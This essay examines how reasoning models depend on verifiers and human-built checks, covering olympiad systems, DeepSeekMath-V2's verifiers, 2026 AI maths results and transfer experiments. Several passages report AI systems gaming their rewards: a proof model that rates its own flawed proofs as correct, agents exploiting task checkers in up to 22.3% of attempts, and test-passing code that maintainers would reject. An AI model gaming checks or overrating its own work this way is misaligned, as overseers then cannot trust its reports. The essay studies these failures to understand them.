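OpenAI's two attempts at the 2024 programming olympiad show how self-checking can replace a procedure that people designed. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how OpenAI chose submissions for o1-ioi, a version of o1. For each part of a problem, the model wrote programs to generate random test inputs and other programs to check whether an input obeyed the rules. OpenAI kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checking programs accepted, ran the candidate solutions on them, and grouped the solutions with identical outputs. It then ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned scoring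 function, the public tests and failures on the generated inputs, using weights tuned on earlier contests. With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points, 57 more than the 156 that fifty random submissions would have averaged.

OpenAI designed nothing comparable for o3. The model ran code while it was answering, and reinforcement learning had trained it to check its work this way. On one string problem, for example, it tested its fast program against a slow but simple one on random strings of one to four letters. The slow program is easier to get right, so a mismatch probably means that the fast one is wrong. Tests this small can miss errors that appear only on large inputs. Still, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, well above the gold threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had passed that threshold only with 10,000 submissions per problem.

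OpenAI concludes that o3's own strategies made the hand-designed ones unnecessary. That is mostly fair, though people still supplied a simple rule for choosing submissions, which was to take the 50 of 1,024 attempts that had used the most computation. It is also hard to know how many points self-testing added, because OpenAI trained o3 much more than o1-ioi and reports no score for o3 without the ability to run code.

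Hand-designed selection still helps other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level at the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b. Their method groups programs by behaviour and ranks the groups, much as OpenAI did for o1-ioi.

### From Lean to prose at the mathematical olympiad

A model can test code by running it, but it can't test a proof that way, so the first successful olympiad systems relied on formal checkers. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 used a symbolic geometry program. The systems took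 up to three days on some problems.

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contest's time limit. No proof checker was involved, so the IMO's own graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

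Google DeepMind says it gave its model a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, along with general hints on how to approach IMO problems. People presumably wrote most of the solutions. If so, the newer system didn't use Lean but still had human-written reasoning to learn from. The comparison with 2024 doesn't show how much these solutions helped, because the model had also changed.

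### How DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no good way to check them. Models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a verifier for proofs written in prose.

They began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and predicts its score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the reward is

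1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

as long as the response follows the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole, because it depends only on the score. A verifier could correctly give a proof 0 while reporting errors that the proof does not contain. To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on their grades. This second model checks whether the faults in a report are real and justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade and continued training. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. However, this improvement was measured by the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it.

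The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. At first this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them, much as the 2023 experiments would suggest. DeepSeek therefore made it follow each proof with a review of its own work, and rewarded both:

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the review. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0 if it gives the proof full marks, and 0.24 if it gives the proof 0 and explains the flaw properly. A sound proof earns 1 if the model recognises it as sound and 0.76 if the model wrongly gives it 0. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

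As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and marking them by hand became slow. DeepSeek automated the marking by running the verifier many times on each new proof. If the verifier reported faults, the meta-verifier checked each report several times. A proof got the lowest reported score if enough confirmed reports gave that score, and it got 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

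The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 reviews of each, and used the reviews to revise the best ones. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 reviews, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians who marked the results found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

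Shao and colleagues report that for every problem the model fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 reviews, and that on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to tell when it has failed. The number of reviews can be misleading, though, because the same model may miss the same error every time. If each review has an independent 10% chance of catching a subtle error, the error survives all 64 only about once in 850 cases. But extra reviews don't help if the model has a blind spot for that kind of error.

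DeepSeekMath-V2 needs no external verifier while it works, but it learned to check proofs from scores that people gave them. People did not supply example proofs for it to imitate. Its success also answers part of Kambhampati's objection, since the training consisted largely of corrections.

### Who checked the discoveries of 2026

People marking Olympiad problems can use known solutions, but open problems have none. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows only barely faster than *n*, as *n*^(1+*o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs for some fixed *δ* above zero.

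OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the model generated the mathematics in one go. People then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks*. One of them, Will Sawin, noticed that a single prime number is enough where the model had used many. He also worked out a definite value for *δ*, 0.014, which the original proof had not given. The result was true without any of this work. But when a model attempts a whole collection of open problems, someone has to establish which of its proofs are right, and here experts did so by reading them. Bloom, another of the nine, wrote that people still play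 "a vital role in discussing, digesting, and improving this proof" (quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that later turned the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The system assumed two older theorems without proving them, and the researchers compared their statements with the original sources by hand.

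Models also do some checking during the research itself. Anthropic describes how Claude found a new bound related to the Riemann zeta function after a staff member who is not a mathematician told it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half and ran thousands of numerical checks, some of them against known zeros of the function. Like o3's comparisons on short strings, these checks can quickly rule out a false idea but can't prove that an idea is true.

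AI also did the formal work for the largest result of the year. Quanta Magazine reports that in September, 10,000 OpenAI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians, resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in three dimensions. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the search took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours, roughly a sixth of the total time, to write the proof in Lean and verify it. No person had to follow the argument before Lean could confirm it.

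Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. When Anthropic's agents formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program compared their statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A new theorem usually has no existing statement to compare with, so a person or a model has to read the formal statement to check its meaning.

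This problem arose in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, *n*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. The site hosting the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

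Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The headline is a little unfair, because Lean checks a proof's steps the same way whoever wrote them. Using copies mattered for the comparison with the printed text, because they could all have misread the same passage. For OpenAI's proof, Szeider read the formal statement himself. His *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports that the statement correctly expresses a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but that this bound still grows more slowly than any exponential, which is enough for a refutation.

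Nobody could have confirmed these algorithms by running them. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's does no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type as Anthropic's gains anything below about 2^6000 variables. The kind of self-testing that o3 learned cannot help here, and only a proof can show that the algorithms work.

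The discovery narrows the theoretical gap between solving 3-SAT and checking a solution, though perhaps not by much. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) for any fixed *ε* above zero, and Anthropic's algorithm is slower than that.

The refutation is now easier to check. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), which builds on this work, cites an "elementary refutation" that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November. Readers who trust neither company's models can use Mazor and Pass's refutation to check the result.

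## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without a verifier?

The discoveries of 2026 came in mathematics, where a reader or a program such as Lean can check that a proof is correct. Most work, including business planning and medical advice, has no such test. Reasoning models learn largely from tasks that have verifiers, so their usefulness on other tasks depends on how much of the skill carries over.

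### The claim that automation follows verifiability

In December 2025, ARC Prize set out the two conditions for reliable automation mentioned earlier, enough knowledge in the model and a verifiable feedback signal. Chollet and colleagues add that collecting the knowledge and building the verifiers is expensive, specialised work, which means many problems that AI could automate aren't yet worth the money. Their main examples, mathematics and programming contests, meet both conditions, so they can't show that either one is necessary.

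Jason Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposing a "law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Sudoku does well by these standards, while a new diet does badly because anyone can propose one in a sentence but finding out whether it works takes years. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing, for example, an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand.

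Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that developers can now automate a job if a model can practise it, whereas programmers in the 1980s had to be able to specify its rules. To practise, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expects other tasks to lag because they depend on imitation or on skill happening to generalise ("fingers crossed"). In a later post that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave verifiable rewards as one of two reasons why coding had advanced so quickly.

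These claims would be less plausible if models still did badly at a task that developers can easily check and have trained on heavily, or if training on something else made models as good at a task with no verifier as they are at checkable tasks. A small improvement on unverifiable tasks would not contradict Karpathy, who only expects progress on them to lag.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he notes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if it is hard to verify. Researchers therefore mostly measure progress on checkable tasks, and would have trouble noticing it on other tasks. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another are better evidence.

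### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of the ones that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains to other tasks than models trained to imitate reasoning traces. Because the models also differed in many other ways, the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once by having it imitate a larger model's correct traces and once by reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for correct answers.

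Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four other reasoning tests from 30% to 51%. The 51% is calculated from the individual scores; the paper's table lists that average as 60.0. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following format instructions, the average rose from 46% to 53%. For the model trained on traces, that average fell to 21%.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

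transferability index = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere / relative gain in mathematics)

The reinforcement learning model's index was about 80 for other reasoning tests and 29 for the remaining tests, but a different benchmark accounts for most of each score. On ACPBench, a planning test, the model rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, compared with at most 37% on any other test in the reasoning group. Excluding ACPBench lowers the reasoning index to about 15, and excluding CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, lowers the index for the remaining tests to about 5.

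The base model seems to have started with a low score because it failed to present its answers properly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues reused the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' experiment with the same Qwen base model and with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, five times its score in the earlier paper. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

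| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
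| IFEval (format instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Training Qwen on mathematics also improved its science, programming and planning in both experiments, though science questions and programs have checkable answers too. Qwen got slightly better at following instructions and spotting false statements in the first experiment, but worse in the second. Its tool use also got worse (30.9% to 22.7%), while Gemma's improved (43.3% to 52.6%). The two Qwen runs are not exact replications, since the first reached a much higher AIME score, and longer training may explain some of the difference. Gemma hardly improved in mathematics, so it had less skill to carry over.

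Imitating traces also hurt performance outside mathematics more than reinforcement learning did in these experiments. Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME after imitation and 33.1% after reinforcement learning, but imitation lowered its programming score from 29.4% to 18.8%. Some of the other losses look like failures to produce a usable answer. Qwen and Gemma both scored 0.0% on one science test after imitation, and that test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a model trained to write long traces.

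### Strategies that don't fit the new task

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their simplified theory, reinforcement learning raises the probability of the strategies that worked most widely in training and drops the rest, without changing the balance among those that survive. If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, its chance of success on a new task becomes

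(base probability of strategies that training favours and that work here) / (base probability of all strategies that training favours)

Suppose a base model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts at a task, searches through cases on 30% and recalls a fact on 20%. Training on mathematics that favours algebra and searching then eliminates recall and leaves the other two methods in the same proportion, so the model searches on 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, of its attempts. If only searching works on the task, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If searching and recall both work, the rate falls from 50% to 37.5%, and if only recall works, it falls from 20% to zero.

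The theory fits results in both directions, so it is hard to refute without knowing beforehand which strategies a task needs. Cheng and colleagues examined strategies directly by having a language model sort responses to 240 questions by method, with 16 responses per question from the base Qwen model and 16 from the trained one. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained one. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method that never appeared among the base model's 16, but a method that the base model uses in 5% of its responses would be missing from a sample of 16 nearly half the time.

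A model can also stop using a learned strategy when the same type of task gets harder. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function on strings of digits and asked for two inputs that produce a given output. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, an output of 3 could come from 3 or 8. The model could work backwards through the code or guess whole strings and test them. A program checked the answers by running the function.

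After reinforcement learning on 18 functions, the model got about 90% right on six new ones, working backwards in 85% of its responses. Pang and Wang then varied the task by asking for more answers, using longer outputs, or using functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they only asked for more answers, but fell to 6% on the functions that change length. On those functions, the model worked backwards less than half the time, and most of its failures were guessing loops that ran until the token limit.

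Mixing in functions with only one possible input nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder problems, and accuracy rose with it. The extra tasks were no more similar to the test problems than the original training tasks were, and not clearly harder. Pang and Wang think they helped because each backward step has one certain result, so training reinforced that strategy more. The experiment covers only one artificial task, but it is a reason for caution about expecting skill to carry over from mathematics to medicine, since the skill here did not carry over to a harder version of the same puzzle, even though a perfect verifier was available for it.

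### From mathematics to conversation

None of these tests is much like an ordinary request to a chatbot. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training with a verifier and training with a learned reward model, which scores a whole response based on human preferences. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, which were either competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. They measured conversation with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judging model compares each response with a reference model's.

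| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
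| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Yin and colleagues stress that the verifier runs fall far short in conversation. More verifiable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown the same weakness on a larger scale.

The table also shows that training only on mathematics, with reward only for right answers, produced 45% of the best model's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. Some of this carry-over must come from the base model learning to give a complete, orderly answer, which can help a lot when the untrained model wins only 4% of comparisons.

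The carry-over in the other direction is more surprising. The model trained on chat had no reference answers in training, yet it roughly matched the mathematics model on MATH-500 and HumanEval. The mathematics model, which was trained with a verifier, kept a small lead on AIME (14.3% to 11.7%) and a larger one on the short programming problems of MBPP (61.1% to 56.4%). This fits poorly with a strict reading of Wei's law, because the chat model learned checkable skills from a reward that didn't check answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness. The gains are also of a kind that base models make easily, and 1,000 prompts were enough for most of them. A verifier may matter much more in a long training run that takes a model past what its reward model can judge.

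The conversation scores also need caution, because the model was trained against one learned judge and scored well with another, and both may reward the same kinds of answer. Chat training still led mathematics training with a verifier on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 to 62.8), but only human readers could show how much better the answers are.

### Code that passes the tests

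Programming allows a more direct comparison, because people can review work that a verifier has accepted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, arranged such a review for SWE-bench Verified, the set of repair tasks from real software projects. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four experienced maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* adds that METR mixed in human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so the human repairs show how often they reject work that is known to be good.

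Even after adjusting for this, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of passing contributions. If that held for a model that passes the tests on 60% of tasks, maintainers would accept its repairs without changes on about 30% of tasks.

The tests check behaviour, while a maintainer also has to read the code and maintain it for years. So the result is what one would expect if models learn mainly what the verifier rewards. It doesn't prove that, because the agents had one try and no feedback, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR says it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be different for current models.

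Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a software project's tests often come from one particular change and reject other valid solutions. Some of the repairs that failed the tests may therefore have been acceptable, and the 30% in the example could be too low.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) how often its agents succeeded at real work in its own laboratory. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

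If verifiability explained the difference, the order would be reversed. Code that serves models is among the easiest work to check, because an engineer can run it, compare its output with the old version's and measure its speed. Monitoring a training run takes more judgement, such as deciding whether an odd bump in a graph matters.

The figures aren't a clean test, though. Most training runs may be healthy most of the time, so an agent could often succeed by correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, under heavy load and on particular hardware, and a small test may miss faults that appear only in use. A realistic test of a serving system could fail two of Wei's conditions, speed and low noise.

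Length and complexity may matter more than either. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had already reported that its agents struggled with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have to compare tasks of equal length and difficulty that differ in how easy they are to check.

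### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without stated rules or goals. Untrained people can play the games, and at least two people solved each of the 135 environments. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports scores of only 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a cost of about $10,000, and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The scoring compares how efficiently people and models use their actions, so a model can solve some levels and still score close to zero.

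ARC Prize read 160 of the two models' runs. The models often noticed what an action did but not its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus worked out within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for *Breakout*, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks.

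Another error occurred in a game about matching and pushing shapes. Opus finished the first level in 37 actions under the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough to finish by accident, but Opus treated its success as confirmation, carried the theory into the second level and got stuck there. Finishing a level is a kind of verifier, but it checks only the outcome, so Opus could pass with a wrong explanation of the game.

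By September the best score was far higher, at 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the improvement since spring may have come from how people run the models. OpenAI reports that an intermediate model, GPT-5.6, scored higher with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one turn to the next and compress it when it grew too long. Without that reasoning, a model loses its theories about the game after each move.

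The rise doesn't prove that reasoning now carries over to unfamiliar tasks, because games meet all of Karpathy's conditions. A program can restart them, play them quickly and tell when a level is finished, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for practice. Without knowing what GPT-6 Astra trained on, outsiders can't tell whether it learned to explore in general or learned to play games of this type. The spring scores do show that an available verifier doesn't help a model until someone trains with it.

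### Turning judgement into a reward

Developers don't have to wait for skill to carry over. They can also try to build verifiers for open-ended work, and the most direct way is to write a rubric for each question and have a judging model apply it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

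*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby. An invented rubric might have these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby this young with a fever needs urgent medical care | 1.0 |
| Gives the temperature that counts as a fever | 0.7 |
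| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.3 |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.9 |

A response that sends the parent to a doctor and avoids aspirin, but omits the temperature details, earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A response that gives both details and avoids aspirin, but never mentions a doctor, also earns 0.66. Any doctor would prefer the first. Whoever writes the rubric could fix this case by putting a larger weight on seeing a doctor, but would have to foresee the problem. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so that the judge decides how much each item counts. This worked better than adding up the weights.

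Their best version improved on a judge that rated responses without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond. These are relative gains, so 31% could mean a rise from 20 points to about 26. HealthBench also grades responses by rubric, which favours a model trained to meet rubrics. The advantage was small on GPQA, which has an answer key.

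A rubric can fail even if the judge applies it perfectly. Gupta and Joshi count badly specified criteria among the errors of rubric-based rewards, alongside the wrong verdicts that judging models are prone to. If many rubrics reward telling the user to see a doctor, a model can learn to say so in every response, even to someone with a paper cut. A criterion against needless alarm would help, but the rubric's author would have to specify when alarm is needless, which is most of what a doctor is trained to judge.

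Other rewards for open-ended work don't use rubrics. Gorbett and Shirazi's cross-model method rewards text to which a second model assigns a high probability. It used prompts from a standard collection but none of its preference labels. They say that it matches DPO, a common way of training on such labels, but their model won only 44% of comparisons with the DPO version, so "comes close" would be more accurate. As they acknowledge, the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is right, so an original answer could lose to a familiar one.

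### Who writes the rubrics and environments

HealthBench gives an idea of how much work good rubrics take. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician. A developer who wanted rubrics of that quality for training rather than testing might need many times as many criteria, and would need a new set for law, accounting and every other profession.

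Developers build practice environments for work that takes many steps. An environment might be a copy of an online shop, with an instruction to refund a customer and a program that checks the shop's records afterwards. It has to be realistic enough for the skill to be useful outside it, and its checker has to resist shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tool-using tasks with checkers of this kind. The share of attempts that exploited the checker ranged from 0% to 22.3%, depending on the model.

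TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Mechanize, a startup that builds them, was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000. These figures are more than a year old, and Anthropic may not have spent what its leaders discussed, but the figures suggest that laboratories did not expect training on mathematics and existing code to be enough. ARC Prize's point about cost applies here, because environments for a profession with few potential customers may never be worth paying for, even if someone could build them.

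Language models can do part of the writing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, they wrote the training rubrics from reference answers. Rubrics written without the reference answers gave worse results, so the models still needed information about what a good answer contained. Yin and colleagues trained their chat model without rubrics or reference answers, but they used a reward model trained on human preferences. In both cases, people supplied their judgements at an earlier stage, and one set of judgements could be reused in many training runs.

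## Does the dependence limit autonomy?

Every method described so far relies on people for something, even if only for a rule that a program applies millions of times. Some researchers conclude that reasoning models can't progress far without people. Others think this reliance is no worse than a scientist's reliance on a laboratory, or that models will soon supply what people now provide.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

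Chollet's contrast between o3 and AlphaZero takes up only a sentence or two of ARC Prize's post, but the argument behind it has roughly this form:

1. A system can improve on its own only if it can learn to produce and judge its attempts without people.
2. AlphaZero could do this for board games.
3. A reasoning model can't, because it learns to write and judge chains of thought from examples that experts labelled.
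4. So a reasoning model can't improve on its own.

R1-Zero is a counterexample to the claim about labelled examples. A defender of the argument could widen the claim to any help from people, including answer keys. R1-Zero would fail that broader test, but so would AlphaZero, because DeepMind gave it the rules of each game, which determine the legal moves and the winner. AlphaZero did learn to estimate who was ahead partway through a game, but it learned this from final results, which the rules determined. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to look ahead without using the rules to simulate moves, but it still received the result of every game.

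Both kinds of system therefore need an external verifier, but they differ in how much checking one piece of human work allows. A few pages of chess rules are enough to score any number of games, while an answer key needs a separate entry for each problem.

| Verifier | What people supply once | What each new problem needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | The rules | Nothing |
| Puzzle generator | A program that writes puzzles and a rule for checking them | Nothing |
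| Lean | The proof checker and its library | Usually a check that the formal statement means what it should |
| Answer key | A program that compares answers | A question and its answer |
| Rubric | A judging model and its instructions | About ten criteria, in HealthBench's case |

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the program. A fixed set of mathematics problems gets no harder, but Absolute Zero and the puzzle generators imitate this effect by favouring problems that the model sometimes fails.

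AlphaZero could learn independently largely because the rules of chess determine the result of every game. No comparable rules determine whether a business plan is good. Chollet's comparison therefore identifies a real limit, which is that only some subjects have a verifier like the rules of chess. That limit has little to do with whether people wrote the reasoning traces.

A month later, in ARC Prize's analysis, Knoop described R1-Zero as the prototype of a way of training with "zero human bottlenecks", even in acquiring the data. He expected developers to create new training data by running reasoning models and keeping the outputs that a verifier accepts. Paying customers could fund this with their own requests, so the developer with the most customers might pull steadily ahead. "Zero" is an exaggeration for R1-Zero, since DeepSeek lists about 80,000 problems that came with answers or tests.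 The loop Knoop describes also works only when something can check the result, so it could use a request for a sorting program that comes with tests but not a request for a wedding speech.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton made a broader argument in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that methods that learn using large amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human insight.

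They argue that a system that imitates people can learn only what people already know, and that a system whose outputs are rewarded by people can learn only what those people recognise as good, so it will miss any strategy they underrate. They want rewards to come instead from the consequences of a system's actions in its environment. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk in which Sutton presented the same ideas. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton added that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen.

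The claim about imitation is hard to apply to reasoning models, because they don't only imitate. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture presumably began by learning from human text, as other language models do, but it found a disproof that had eluded people for 80 years. So starting from human data doesn't limit a model to what people have already discovered. OpenAI hasn't said enough about the training to show what made the result possible, though Silver and Sutton would probably credit reinforcement learning.

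The claim about judgement is sounder, but the limit is higher than it first appears. Nine mathematicians could follow the proof although none of them had thought of it. People can often recognise a good idea they could not have produced, so the limit is what they can recognise. On some tasks, that still isn't far above what they can do themselves. He et al. cite the essay for the concern that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models match or overtake the experts who would provide them.

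Tests of research judgement show how this dependence could limit autonomy. Anthropic's TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model scores well by preferring the proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Researchers agree with the benchmark's labels about 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

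Both benchmarks score answers against researchers' choices, so a model would lose points for having a better idea than anyone in the field. A developer who used either score as a reward would impose the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, because the model would learn to propose what researchers would have proposed anyway.

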